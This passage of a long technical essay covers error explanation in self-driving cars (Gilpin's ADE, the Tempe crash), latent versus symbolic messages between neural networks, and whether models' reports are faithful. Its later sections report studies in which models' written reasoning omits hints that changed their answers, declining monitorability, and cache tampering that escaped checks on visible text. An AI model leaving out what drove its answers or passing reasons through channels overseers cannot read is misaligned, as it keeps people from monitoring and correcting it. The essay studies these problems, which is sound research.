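         (monitor, recommend, discount)

lidar    (monitor, judgement, reasonable)
         (object 4, has size, large)
         (object 4, moving, true)
         (object 4, has property, avoid)
         (monitor, recommend, avoid)

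tactics  (monitor, judgement, reasonable)
         (car, moving, true)
         (car, direction, forward)
         (car, speed, fast)
         (monitor, recommend, proceed)
```

The synthesizer used them as follows:

1. Lidar recommended "avoid" and tactics recommended "proceed", so there was a conflict to settle.
2. The vision monitor had found nothing in its common-sense data to connect a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, except that all three could be in the same place. The synthesizer therefore discounted the labels but kept the detection of something at that location.
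3. It tested the safety goal. Object 4 failed all three alternatives in the tree, because it was moving, near and large. (The thesis prints only the most important triples, and "near" is not among them.)
4. The threat rule applied, and the synthesizer added a new triple, (object 4, is a, threat).
5. It sided with lidar and gave its advice in English: "The best option is to veer and slow down." It added that the car was going too fast to stop suddenly, that vision was inconsistent, and that lidar had a strong reason to avoid the object.

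An investigator could follow this record of the decision much more easily than the Uber car's log. But the result depends almost entirely on the triple (object 4, moving, true). If the lidar monitor had received one of the real car's "static" predictions instead, the triple's value would have been "false", and the threat rule would not have applied. The vision monitor's reasons did not affect the threat rule, which would have given the same result if the vision monitor had reported nothing.

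The safety rule can't rank braking above swerving or driving on, because once a threat is present the goal has already failed in the current state, whatever the car does next. The advice about speed matches one of the tactics rules, that a fast car should not stop suddenly. In Tempe that would probably have been bad advice. From 45 mph, a car that brakes at 7 m/s² stops in about 29 metres, a distance it would cover in 1.4 seconds without braking. Lidar first detected the woman 5.2 seconds before impact, so for most of that time a hard stop would have worked, without needing a clear lane to swerve into.

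ADE also worked on the log after the simulated drive ended, so the experiment doesn't show whether it could have given its advice in time.

### Errors added to real driving data

A single crash can't show how often a method works. Public driving data doesn't help much either, because its creators have removed the mistakes. Gilpin therefore added errors to a small version of nuScenes with 18,538 annotations, each giving an object's label, size and position. In every frame, she altered about half the objects, chosen at random. She either replaced the label or changed the size by a random amount of up to two standard deviations, so that few of the new sizes were absurd. ADE then had to identify the objects with errors. The table shows the averages of ten runs.

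| How ADE settled conflicts | Correct | False positives | False negatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| No synthesizer; report every subsystem's errors | 85.6% | 7.1% | 7.3% |
| Always prefer one subsystem | 88.9% | 7.9% | 3.2% |
| Use the safety priority | 93.5% | 4.8% | 1.7% |

The safety priority cut the total error from 14.4 to 6.5 percent and the false negatives (errors that ADE missed) from 7.3 to 1.7 percent. The system that reports every subsystem's errors missed the most, though it should have missed the fewest, and the thesis doesn't explain why.

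A larger share of ADE's alarms would be false on the road, where errors are much rarer. Each row adds up to 100, so the percentages appear to be shares of all objects. If half the objects were unaltered, the 4.8 percent of false positives means that ADE wrongly flagged 9.6 percent of the unaltered objects. It caught 96.6 percent of the altered ones. Suppose that a car's software makes an error on 10 objects in every 1,000. At the same rates, ADE would flag about 10 real errors and 95 correctly handled objects, so roughly nine out of ten alarms would be false.

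ADE can detect an error and still respond to it badly. In one example, the program changed a pedestrian's label to "traffic cone". ADE detected that the object was too tall for a cone, which is the kind of contradiction that a shared vocabulary should expose. But its output ended with "Ignoring objects detected to the right", and the pedestrian was on the right. ADE dropped a correct detection because of a bad label, although its design calls for keeping the detection.

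These errors were also convenient because random changes to labels and sizes are independent of each other, whereas a frozen camera or heavy rain would affect many objects at once and in the same way. Gilpin wanted to test ADE on the real mistakes of leading vision programs, but most of their code was not public, and the rest would have needed major changes. The experiment also didn't compare ADE with a numerical method. All three versions used the same symbolic monitors, so the gain of eight percentage points is evidence that the synthesizer's priority rule helps, but not that symbols work better than sensor fusion.

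### How a repeated error became a rule

Gilpin also wanted the monitors to learn, so that engineers would not have to write every rule. The test used a small robot car that drove past red, yellow and green cones, which stood for the colours of a traffic light. When the colours came in an unexpected order, the monitor wrote an error in the log. The rule learner then read the log:

1. It looked for errors that had occurred more than once.
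2. It scored the wording of each explanation from −5 (very negative) to 5, using an existing program for detecting sentiment.
3. If the score was neutral or positive, it turned the explanation into a new rule.

One log contained the line "ERROR red appeared after green" twice. The learner wrote a rule that accepts red after green, so the monitor would no longer flag it. This counted as a success in the experiment. Traffic lights follow different sequences in different places, and a car that flagged every unfamiliar one would be useless. Across 15 sequences of cones, the learner made new rules for the five with repeated errors and none for the other ten, as Gilpin intended.

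But repetition is a bad test of whether an error is harmless. A broken sensor repeats its mistakes, so this learner could make the monitor accept the faults it should catch. The sentiment score offers little protection, because it gave "I saw a car run a red light" a neutral 0, and the sentence would qualify for a rule if a car saw this happen often enough. Gilpin raises a similar case, in which a car repeatedly sees emergency vehicles pass red lights and must not conclude that it may do so too. Gilpin concludes that the learner needs more context and a person to check its rules.

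### Later work

Gilpin, Penubarthi and Kagal presented ADE again in *Explaining Multimodal Errors in Autonomous Vehicles* (2021). They described symbolic explanations as a "debugging language" and kept the synthesizer and its priorities. They tested ADE on driving scenarios and data, and left other ways of evaluating errors to future work.

Testing had been the main gap in the thesis, and it proposed tasks that a machine could complete only by explaining itself. In one, a person and a program would exchange explanations until they found the cause of a software fault. Another was Hanabi, a cooperative card game where players see everyone's cards but their own and can give only certain kinds of hints. Such tasks would measure whether an explanation helps whoever receives it, which neither the ratings nor the inserted errors measured. Gilpin's *Recent & Upcoming Talks* includes two later talks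 on testing, one from 2021 on a diagnosis tool and testing framework for autonomous driving, and one from 2023 on how people test self-driving cars and explain their failures.

In *Accountability Layers*, Gilpin (2023) addresses explanations that are wrong. People can correct or withdraw a bad explanation, but machines generally can't. Gilpin proposes treating an explanation as layers of information, to which designers could add a layer for users' comments or one for how much confidence the explanation deserves. Gilpin also wants to extend the approach to other robots, combine it with neural networks, and anticipate failures instead of only explaining them afterwards. The paper is a short statement of plans and reports no new experiment. It doesn't specify how a machine would discover that one of its explanations was wrong.

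## Words or vectors between neural networks

The vision software in ADE has to put its findings into a few words before any other part can use them. Engineers can skip this step by copying one network's internal numbers into another network. Such a *latent message* can hold far more information than a short report, and nobody has to design a vocabulary for it. But critics of neural networks argued in the 1980s that patterns of numbers lack the structure that sentences have, and their argument still matters for what a latent message can express.

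### Recombining the parts of a thought

Anyone who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John. Fodor and Pylyshyn called this *systematicity* in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988). It is easy to explain if thoughts have parts, as sentences do, because the two thoughts then have the same parts in different positions. A neural network, they argued, could learn a pattern for one of these thoughts without having one for the other. Engineers could design a network that keeps the parts separate and rearranges them by rule, but that would only be a new kind of hardware for processing symbols.

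Paul Smolensky replied with a way to give a pattern parts. In the version he published in 1990, the system multiplies a vector for each thing by a vector for its role. Suppose (the figures are invented) that a car is (1, 2) and a bicycle is (3, −1), that the role of passing something is (0.6, 0.8), and that the role of being passed is (0.8, −0.6). Multiplying every number in one vector by every number in the other gives four products for each thing, and the system adds them up:

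```
car, passing                   0.6   0.8   1.2   1.6
bicycle, being passed          2.4  -1.8  -0.8   0.6
the car passes the bicycle     3.0  -1.0   0.4   2.2
```

"The bicycle passes the car" comes out as 2.6, 1.8, 1.0 and −2.0. None of these numbers means anything alone, but a receiver that knows the role vectors can work out what is passing what. It takes the numbers for the first sentence in pairs and multiplies each pair by the role of passing:

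3.0 × 0.6 − 1.0 × 0.8 = 1 and 0.4 × 0.6 + 2.2 × 0.8 = 2

The result is (1, 2), the car. The bicycle drops out because the two role vectors are at right angles.

Fodor and Brian McLaughlin objected in 1990 that the car's vector is not actually present in the sum, so it can't cause anything. This objection seems weak, because a receiver can recover the vector and act on it. Their other objection, that nothing forces a network to work this way, is harder to dismiss. Lake and Baroni (2018), in *Generalization without Systematicity*, trained networks on many commands such as "walk twice", but on "jump" only by itself. The networks then failed on almost every longer command containing "jump". In 2023 Lake and Baroni trained a network on a long series of small artificial languages, and it then recombined new words about as well as people did. Networks can learn this ability, but engineers have to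 test for it, because a network that recognises pedestrians and bicycles may still fail on a pedestrian pushing a bicycle.

Distributed representations also have advantages, and the most important is probably that they capture similarity. Silver and Mitchell (2023) report in *The Roles of Symbols in Neural-based AI* that brain activity for the word "celery" is more like the activity for "tomato" than for "airplane". If a program stores "celery" and "tomato" as separate symbols in a plain list, learning something about one teaches it nothing about the other unless somebody adds a rule. With vectors, some of what it learns about one carries over to the other. Silver and Mitchell conclude that thinking happens in distributed patterns and that symbols are mainly tools for communicating with others, though people also use them to describe and guide their own thoughts. This is close to Fedorenko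 and colleagues' view of language.

Vectors can also express uncertainty between words. In CIPHER, a method from 2023, a language model sends the average of the vectors for all the candidate words, weighted by their probabilities, instead of choosing one word. But an average can mislead. If "left" were −1 and "right" were 1 on a single scale, giving them equal probability would produce an average of 0, which might mean "straight on". Longer vectors make such coincidences less likely.

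Vectors make it easier to train parts together. If a car brakes too late in training, a program can calculate how a small change to each number in a message would have changed the braking, and adjust the network that sent it accordingly. The same calculation doesn't work on a word like "pedestrian", because a word can't be changed by a small amount. Engineers have less direct ways to train networks that send discrete messages such as words.

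### How much a message can hold

A language model writes in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. If it has 128,000 tokens to choose from, each one carries at most log₂ 128,000 ≈ 17 bits. A vector of 4,096 16-bit numbers can hold 65,536 bits, about 3,900 times as much. Liu (2026) makes the same comparison with slightly different figures in *Beyond Tokens*, a survey of latent communication, and notes that a message can have more than one token. By this arithmetic, about six pages of text could hold as much as the vector.

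In *Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems*, Zou, Qiu and colleagues (2025) estimate more cautiously that reasoning in vectors can be 377 times as efficient as reasoning in text for a model with vectors of 4,096 numbers. The figure follows if each number can take only three values, so that a vector can hold about 6,500 bits.

Even this may be far more than a receiver can use, because many of the bits in a vector record differences too small for it to respond to. If it can distinguish only four levels of each number, the 65,536 bits shrink to 8,192. The numbers also tend to vary together. In one experiment that Silver and Mitchell describe, a model predicted about 10,000 measurements of brain activity from 25 numbers for each word. Its predictions were accurate enough to match two new words to the right scans 79 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

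A vector may also contain no new information for the network that receives it, for example when two copies of a network read the same question. Sending it may still save computation, but it adds no evidence.

### Exchanges in codes and in words

Some early experiments suggested that limiting the messages between modules of a network could improve its performance. In *Discrete-Valued Neural Communication*, Dianbo Liu, Lamb and colleagues (2021) cut each message into segments and replaced every segment with the nearest entry in a codebook that all the modules shared. With 512 entries and eight segments, for instance, a message would carry 72 bits. The restricted networks often did better on situations that differed from their training, such as scenes with a different number of objects. A likely reason is that this rounding removes small variations, so a receiver more often gets a message it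 has already learned to handle. Although the entries were discrete and shared, the networks had learned them, and they had no agreed meaning for people.

Words could connect networks that had never trained together. In *Socratic Models* (2022), Zeng and colleagues at Google used a vision model to choose phrases that fitted a picture, then gave these to a language model as text. The language model could then write a caption or answer questions without further training. Its captions were worse than those of systems trained for captioning, and it could use only the details of the picture that the phrases mentioned.

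Zhuge and colleagues (2023), in *Mindstorms in Natural Language-Based Societies of Mind*, went further and built groups of up to 129 models. In some groups, a language model questioned several vision models over multiple rounds. It could ask for details the first description had left out, which is an advantage over a fixed report. But most language models of 2022 and 2023 couldn't process pictures, so they needed descriptions. Many newer models process both text and pictures and don't need descriptions.

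### Passing on a memory

Most latent messages in recent work consist of a model's working memory. As a language model reads, each of its layers calculates a key vector and a value vector for every token. To process a later token, the model compares it with the stored keys and mixes the values whose keys fit best. The stored keys and values form the *KV cache*, the model's memory of the text so far.

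Fu, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Cache-to-Cache*, connected the caches of two different models. One is the "sharer" and the other, the "receiver", gives the answer:

1. Both models read the question and build their own caches.
2. A small network, the fuser, combines the two caches layer by layer and calculates a correction to the receiver's cache.
3. A gate in each layer determines whether to add the correction.
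4. The receiver answers from its altered cache.

Training on 500,000 general examples changes only the fuser, not the language models. In the main tests, the receiver was a very small model with 0.6 billion parameters (the numbers a network learns in training). The table gives its average scores on four sets of multiple-choice questions when another small model was the sharer.

| Arrangement | Correct |
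|---|---|
| Receiver alone | 37.0% |
| Receiver alone, after training on the same examples | 41.5% |
| Sharer writes an analysis for the receiver | 42.6% |
| Fuser connects the receiver to a copy of itself | 46.4% |
| Fuser connects the receiver to the sharer | 48.0% |

The fuser beat text by more than five points, but the models that exchanged text had not been trained to do so. The comparison with the copy is more informative, because the receiver gained 11 points with the sharer's help and 9.5 when connected only to a copy of itself. Fu and colleagues take the remaining 1.5 points as evidence that the two models understand the questions in complementary ways. They may be right, but most of the improvement did not depend on a different model.

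The saving in time is clearer. On one of the tests, exchanging text took about 1.6 seconds per question, and the sharer spent 1.3 seconds of that writing 80 tokens. The fuser took 0.09 seconds, and the whole process with the fuser took less than half a second.

Zou and colleagues' system, LatentMAS, needs no training. It uses copies of one model as a planner, a critic, a refiner and a solver. Instead of writing, each agent feeds its last internal vector back in as its next input, for up to 80 steps. It then passes its whole cache to the next agent, and only the solver writes an answer. These are the percentages of correct answers for a model with 8 billion parameters:

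| Test | One agent | Four agents, text | Four agents, vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 81.1 | 92.3 | 93.8 |
| Medicine | 53.0 | 75.0 | 75.3 |
| Science, harder questions | 91.0 | 94.6 | 94.4 |
| Programming | 64.8 | 69.5 | 74.6 |

Having four agents usually mattered much more than whether they communicated in text or vectors. Across all the tests and model sizes, LatentMAS scored an average of 2.8 percent higher than agents communicating in text. On one competition with 30 mathematics problems, the reported gain of 3.4 points amounts to one problem. But LatentMAS was about four times as fast and generated 71 percent fewer tokens, so its main benefit is efficiency.

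Whether latent messages save time depends on where the models run. According to Liu's survey, the time a latent message saves must exceed the time it takes to set up the transfer, send the data, adapt it to the receiver and insert it. Suppose a model has 36 layers and stores 2,048 numbers per token in each, at two bytes per number. A cache for 1,000 tokens then takes up 147 megabytes. If both models run on the same chip, the receiver can often use the cache where it is. Over a network cable that carries 125 megabytes per second, sending the cache takes 1.2 seconds, while the same text takes up a few kilobytes. A car whose parts run on separate computers could therefore lose time by sending caches instead of text.

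### Swapping the messages

A better score doesn't prove that the receiver used what the sender sent. In *When Does Latent Communication Pay?*, Cheng, Das and Ramnath (2026) tested whether it did by giving the receiver a cache from a different question. This cache had the same form as the right one, so any drop in accuracy had to come from the mismatch.

The first task was one the receiver couldn't do alone. The sender read four made-up facts, each pairing a name with a code word, and the receiver had to say which name went with a given word. An 8-billion-parameter model answered all 1,500 questions correctly when given the right cache from LatentMAS, but only about 24 percent when the cache held unrelated facts, roughly what guessing among four names would give. Latent messages can evidently transmit specific facts, at least between copies of one model.

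On standard tests, where the receiver also had the question, the swap made almost no difference. For school mathematics and science questions, Cheng and colleagues could rule out an effect of more than 2.8 points in either direction for three sizes of the Qwen3 model, 2.8 points being the average gain over text that Zou and colleagues had claimed. In medicine, replacing the cache with zeros lowered the receiver's score by 14.7 points, but using a cache from the wrong question lowered it by only 0.4. The receiver seems to have needed a well-formed cache in front of its own, but not necessarily one from the same question.

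Zhang and Emu (2026) ran similar swaps in *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?* and got more varied results. On difficult mathematics problems, latent messages raised a 4-billion-parameter model's score by 15 points. Messages from other problems raised it by 8.3, so the content accounted for the other 6.7. On school mathematics, latent messages lowered the same model's score by 1 point. Messages from other problems lowered it by 6.2, and the right content added back 5.2. With an 8-billion-parameter model, messages from other problems raised the school mathematics score and the right content lowered it. The school mathematics results come from only 100 and 60 problems, whereas Cheng and colleagues used 500 questions and five runs for each condition. *Hidden Messages Between Diffusion Language Model Agents* (2026) adopts the same kind of swap as a necessary test of whether content gets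 through.

Cheng and colleagues also tested other systems on the task with made-up facts. KVComm, which sends only some layers of the cache, transmitted part of the information. They detected no transfer of specific facts through Cache-to-Cache's released fuser, though the pair of models they tested is not in that paper's main results. The strongest evidence for latent messages comes from identical models, so we can infer little from it about a car's camera and lidar, which have private facts to report but whose networks are not copies of each other.

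### Conclusions in words, reasons in vectors

A message can also combine the two formats. Mou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HyLaT*, trained agents to send six vectors in place of an explanation, followed by a short text that states the answer. In training, the model produces each answer twice, once after a written explanation and once after the vectors, and learns to reach a similar internal state just before the answer in both cases. Two agents then train on conversations so that each learns to use the other's vectors.

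In the main tests, three agents discussed 300 questions from each of eight collections, over two rounds. All used a model with 1 billion parameters:

| Arrangement | Correct | Tokens | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent, no extra training | 46.2% | 114 | 1.3 |
| Words, no extra training | 49.5% | 1,248 | 13.2 |
| Words, trained | 58.4% | 505 | 5.5 |
| Vectors until the last round, trained | 56.2% | 57 | 0.7 |
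| HyLaT | 57.8% | 72 | 1.5 |

There were 2,400 questions in all, so chance could easily account for the small gap between HyLaT and trained agents that used words. But HyLaT was nearly four times as fast, and an agent that only understands words can still take part in the discussion. Agents using CIPHER's averaged word vectors scored 49.8 percent, about the same as untrained agents that used words. Training improved the agents' answers much more than any change of format did. Mou and colleagues tested only models of 1 and 3 billion parameters, so it's unclear whether larger ones would benefit in the same way.

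HyLaT's messages give the conclusion in readable form and the reasons in vectors that no person or rule-based program can read. The proposal for symbolic reports requires the opposite division. Another agent can reject "the answer is B", but it can't identify the step that went wrong.

### A common language without symbols

Separately trained networks use different numbers for the same thing, but their vectors can be made comparable without translating them into symbols. In *Relative representations enable zero-shot latent space communication*, Moschella and colleagues (2022) describe each item by its similarity to a set of shared examples, called anchors.

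Suppose that two networks have seen the same photograph of a pedestrian and the same photograph of a lorry, and then both see a new object. Similarity here is the cosine of the angle between two vectors (the figures are invented):

| | First network | Second network |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| Lorry | (0, 1) | (−1, 0) |
| New object | (0.6, 0.8) | (−0.8, 0.6) |
| Similarity of new object to pedestrian, lorry | 0.6, 0.8 | 0.6, 0.8 |

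The second network's vectors are rotated by a right angle relative to the first's, so the two networks' vectors for the new object differ, but its similarities to the anchors are the same in both. Another part that has learned to use these similarities can therefore take its input from either network. Moschella and colleagues connected separately trained networks in this way without further training.

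Vec2vec, from *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* by Jha and colleagues (2025), translates between the vectors that different models produce for text, without needing any shared examples. It is trained to make the translated vectors hard to distinguish from the target model's own, and to recover the originals when translating back. In the best cases, the translations had a cosine similarity of 0.92 to the correct vectors, where 1 would mean the same direction. This works because models that learn from similar texts arrange their vectors in similar ways. Different people's brains also seem to represent words in similar ways. Silver and Mitchell describe a program that could use a person's brain scan to identify which word they were reading, although it had learned only from other people's scans.

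A common language can therefore use vectors instead of symbols and still reduce the number of translators needed. Liu describes a system called Vision Wormhole, in which each model has one translator into a shared vector space and one out of it.

But the parts do need something in common. Anchors work like a vocabulary, because the parts must share them in advance, and "0.6 like photograph 1" means nothing to a part that hasn't seen photograph 1. A translation also can't supply anything the sender's sensor didn't measure, such as colour if the sensor is a lidar. Even two language models can be hard to connect. When Fu and colleagues replaced the receiver's cache entirely with a translated version of the sharer's, the receiver got only 20.7 percent of the answers right, which is worse than guessing. The fuser worked only when it added to the receiver's own cache. *Think Before You Speak* (2026)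 presents a way to mix the caches of models of different sizes without a trained fuser, but the caches must have the same dimensions.

### What a receiver could dispute

Suppose the lidar network sends the planner a latent message about object 4 that conflicts with the radar network's output. The radar network can still challenge the source, because engineers can label a vector with its sensor and time, as they can a triple. Liu recommends attaching the model's identity and a digital fingerprint of the data so that the receiver can detect tampering.

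Challenging the conclusion is harder. The radar's program can measure how far the lidar's vector is from its own, but the distance doesn't show whether the difference concerns speed, width or something irrelevant. Engineers can train a classifier to read "moving" from the lidar's vector, but this translates the vector into a symbol, and the radar's program then challenges the symbol rather than the vector.

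If a challenge to "moving" succeeds, the planner should then drop that claim but keep "large". This is simple in Smolensky's scheme, where a program that knows the role vectors can subtract the four numbers for "bicycle, being passed" and leave the car untouched. In an ordinary trained network, nobody has specified the roles, and changing the vector to remove one claim may disturb others.

Receivers don't seem to report problems by themselves either. When Cheng and colleagues gave the receiver the facts from a different question, it gave that other question's correct answer about 64 percent of the time, even though the code word in its own question did not appear in those facts. A program that looked the word up in a list would have found no entry and could have reported an error.

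Developers have tried to make latent messages easier to inspect. LatentMAS has a debugging mode that turns its vectors into text. *Draft-KV* (2026) trains a system to reconstruct text from the messages before using them for a task. With both methods, other parts of the machine could dispute the text, but the receiver would still act on the vectors. Liu cites research in which checks on the visible text missed tampering with the cache.

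### Vectors and named objects in current cars

Developers of self-driving cars already have to decide which information to pass on as vectors and which as named objects. In October 2025, Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's driving software, described the company's approach, in which a single neural network takes in camera images and produces the car's controls. He argued that the boundary between seeing and planning is hard to define. One of his examples contrasted chickens that wanted to cross the road with geese that only wanted to stay where they were. He thought it would be difficult to design a vocabulary for such intentions, so the network should pass them on in latent form.

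A triple such as (object 4, intends, cross) would describe the chickens well enough. Vectors have a real advantage in describing every degree of intention and all the small movements that reveal it, which is harder. Tesla has kept some readable outputs. Elluswamy wrote that the network can also produce a three-dimensional map of occupied space and descriptions in words, which engineers can use to examine its decisions.

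Waymo's driving system uses both formats. *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes an encoder that combines camera, lidar and radar data and produces both named objects and learned vectors. A slower model that works with images and language handles unusual scenes, such as a burning vehicle. Both send their output to another network, which predicts what other road users will do and proposes paths for the car. Because the parts exchange vectors, Waymo can train them together. Waymo can also check the named objects and road features, and a separate layer of software verifies the proposed path before the car follows it.

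Nvidia's Alpamayo-R1, also from 2025, uses words in the planning itself. The model generates a short explanation that links the scene to a driving decision, and another component then generates the path. Nvidia reports that on difficult cases this improved planning accuracy by up to 12 percent over a version that produced only a path. So written reasons may help a network plan, even if no other component challenges them.

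Of the three, Waymo's design comes closest to sending symbols alongside numbers. It would have solved part of the problem in Tempe, because a planner that receives vectors as well as labels can keep some information about an object when its label changes. But a program that checks the path can compare it only with what the car has named or measured, so it can't check the path against an object that reaches the planner only as part of a vector.

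## Does the report match the state?

Waymo's planner receives named objects and learned vectors together, so a name can be correct and still have little influence on the planner's proposed path. Any part that computes in one form and reports in another may likewise report something that has little influence on its behaviour. A report is *faithful* to the degree that it states what drives the part's behaviour. Faithfulness differs from accuracy, which is being true of the world, and from plausibility, which is being believable to whoever receives the report.

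Suppose a car brakes as it approaches a bridge, and its braking network reports "pedestrian ahead". There is a pedestrian, and a radar would confirm it, but the network reacted to the dark shadow of the bridge. The report is accurate and plausible but not faithful. If instead the camera freezes and the car drives on because the old picture shows an empty road, "the road is empty" is a faithful report of the reason but may be false. A faithful report can also seem implausible. If the network had reported that it was braking for a shadow, a monitor like Gilpin's might have rejected the true reason because no rule connects shadows with danger.

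Engineers could expose the false report by showing the network altered scenes in a simulator:

| Scene | Report | Does the car brake? |
|---|---|---|
| pedestrian and shadow | pedestrian ahead | yes |
| pedestrian, no shadow | pedestrian ahead | no |
| shadow, no pedestrian | road is clear | yes |

The report depends on the pedestrian, but the brakes depend on the shadow. A log from the road can't show this difference because it would contain only the first scene.

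### Split-brain patients

People give unfaithful reports too. The best-known examples come from patients whose surgeons had cut the main bundle of nerve fibres between the brain's two halves to treat severe epilepsy. In the 1970s, Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux tested one of them, known as P.S. They showed him two pictures while he looked at a point between them, so that each half of his brain received only the picture on the opposite side. The left half, which controlled his speech, received a chicken's claw, and the right half received a snowy scene. He then had to point to related pictures. His right hand, which the left half controlled, chose a chicken, and his left hand chose a shovel.

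When asked why, he said that the claw goes with the chicken, and that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed. The half of his brain that answered had not received the snowy scene, but it could see the left hand pointing at a shovel, and it produced a plausible reason. The experimenters knew the reason was wrong only because they had chosen the pictures.

The surgery had removed a connection that most people have, so the experiment doesn't show how often other people invent reasons. But a machine has the same weakness if engineers attach a language model to explain the planner's choices but give it only those choices as input.

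### Where to intervene

The right test depends on how the machine produces its reports. An outside translator can read a part's state and report it. The part can describe itself, as a language model does when someone asks why it gave an answer. Or the part can base its decision on the report, as a concept bottleneck model does.

| Design | Intervention | Sign of a false report |
|---|---|---|
| Outside translator | change the state | the behaviour changes but the report doesn't |
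| Self-description | plant a known state, then ask | the part denies it or reports something else |
| Decision passes through the report | change the report | the decision stays the same |

When an outside translator writes the report, engineers can't check the translation by editing the report alone, because the part never reads it. They would first have to turn the edited report back into a state. When the decision is made from the report, editing the report is a necessary test but not a sufficient one, because the decision may also depend on information that has leaked into the report unnoticed. Engineers should therefore change the input as well, and look for cases where the decision changes but the stated reasons don't.

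### Written reasoning and the missing hint

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and the answer is supposed to depend on that reasoning. Researchers often test whether it does by adding hints to questions. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability* (2025) first gives a model a multiple-choice question without a hint, then repeats the question after a sentence such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is B", where B is an option the model did not choose the first time. If the model switches to B, the hint has probably changed its answer, so its reasoning should mention the professor.

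In 2025, Anthropic tested whether models' written reasoning mentioned hints that had changed their answers. Across several kinds of hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned them only 25 percent of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1's 39 percent.

Written reasoning that doesn't mention a hint may still have affected the model's answer. The professor's opinion might have led the model to look for arguments for B, and those arguments might then have determined its answer. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability* holds that reasoning can be faithful without naming the hint. It also warns that searching the text for certain words can mislead, since a model can mention a hint that didn't influence its reasoning.

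Even if this objection is right, the omission matters for other parts of the machine, because a planner can't challenge the professor's authority if the report doesn't mention the professor. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites research that separates faithfulness from *monitorability* because models can appear faithful and still be hard to monitor when they leave out key factors. Model families differ sharply in how often this happens. In September 2026, OpenAI stated that the monitorability of GPT-6 Astra's reasoning had decreased.

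*Lie to Me* also describes tests in which researchers changed the reasoning of Claude models to see whether the answer changed. They cut the reasoning short, inserted mistakes or paraphrased it. Suppose a model has written 17 + 4 = 21 and is about to double the result, and the researchers change 21 to 31. If the model answers 62, it is using the written steps. If it answers 42, it either corrected the mistake or worked out the answer without the text, and this test alone can't show which. Paraphrasing tests whether the answer depends on the exact words rather than their meaning.

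A machine can write symbolic rules and still not follow them. *An AI Called Winter* (Lemmer-Webber, 2026) describes Winter, a bot that runs on a language model and posts on the social network Bluesky. After an automatic moderation system penalised it for posting too much, Winter wrote rules in Datalog, a logic programming language, and now apparently checks them before each post. When Lemmer-Webber asked whether the rules affected its behaviour, Winter replied that the Datalog was "ritual" if it would have done the same thing without the query, and concluded that some of its queries were ritual and others changed what it did.

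In one case, Winter had made three replies in a thread where the rules allowed four, but running the query still led it to reconsider posting another. The limit therefore can't be the whole reason it hesitated. The evidence is mostly Winter's own account, which is what is in doubt, though its operator has confirmed that the program runs. A better test would be to secretly alter the result of a query and see whether Winter still posts.

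### Planted concepts

A part can describe itself correctly without using any information about its internal state. A language model, for example, can report that it is a language model because it learned that sentence in training. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) therefore also requires that the description would change if the state changed, and that the model does not simply infer its state from its own earlier output.

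To know the right answer in advance, Lindsey planted it:

1. Record a model's activations, the internal numbers it computes with, just before it responds to "Tell me about dust". Subtract the average for other words to get a vector for dust.
2. Explain to the model that researchers may plant thoughts in its network.
3. Add the vector to its activations, or add nothing in a control trial.
4. Ask whether it detects a planted thought and, if so, what the thought is about.

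Lindsey counted a trial as a success only if the model reported a planted thought before it named the word, because a model that had already started to write about, say, dust could infer from its own text that the thought had been planted. Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20 percent of trials when the vector for the thought was added at the most effective layer and strength. In 100 control trials with no vector added, it never claimed to detect a planted thought.

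A positive report from this model is therefore much stronger evidence than a denial. In the *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) version of the test, the researchers tell the model that half the trials contain a planted word. At Lindsey's rates, the model would detect 10 of the 50 planted words in 100 trials. If it denied that there was a planted word in the other 40 trials and the 50 control trials, 40 of its 90 denials would be wrong, so a denial would lower the chance of a planted word only from 50 to 44 percent.

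The model sometimes mentioned a planted thought while denying that it had detected one. With "ocean" planted, it denied detecting a thought and added that the ocean remained calm. Successful reports often included details that nobody could verify, such as that the thought felt overly intense. Lindsey warns that these details may be embellishments, so one report may combine a claim that comes from the model's state with others that don't.

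Another of Lindsey's experiments resembles the one with P.S. Lindsey inserted the word "bread" into a conversation where it made no sense, as if the model had written it. The model normally called the word an accident. But when Lindsey also added the vector for bread to its activations before that point, the model, like P.S., claimed to have intended something it had not chosen. The speaking half of P.S.'s brain had no access to the relevant state, whereas the model seems to have checked its earlier state, which Lindsey had altered. So a part that does inspect itself can still give a false report if the fault has also corrupted what it inspects.

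### Putting activations into words

A part may also lack the ability to report what its state contains, and in that case a separate model can try to read it. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built such a translator from two copies of the language model they were studying. One copy, the verbalizer, receives a vector of activations and writes a short description. The other, the reconstructor, receives only the description and tries to rebuild the vector. Training rewards the verbalizer when the rebuilt vector is close to the original. The usual score is

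1 − (error of the rebuilt vectors) / (error of always guessing the average vector)

where the errors are average squared distances. A perfect copy scores 1, and the trained pairs scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

This score doesn't require the description to be true. Suppose the verbalizer wrote "dog" whenever a network was about to brake for a shadow, and the reconstructor learned to turn "dog" back into that state. The score would be perfect even though the description was false. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues start both copies on summaries of ordinary text and penalise the verbalizer for drifting from that style, which keeps the descriptions readable but doesn't make them correct.

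Šekrst and Geld's main objection in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) is that a description can contain enough information to identify a state and still be wrong about what the state does. They prefer tests that don't depend on the explanation. In one such test, researchers asked Claude Haiku 3.5 for the capital of the US state that contains Dallas, and found an internal feature they labelled "Texas". When they replaced it with a feature for California, the model answered "Sacramento" instead of "Austin". If the label had been wrong, this test could have exposed the error.

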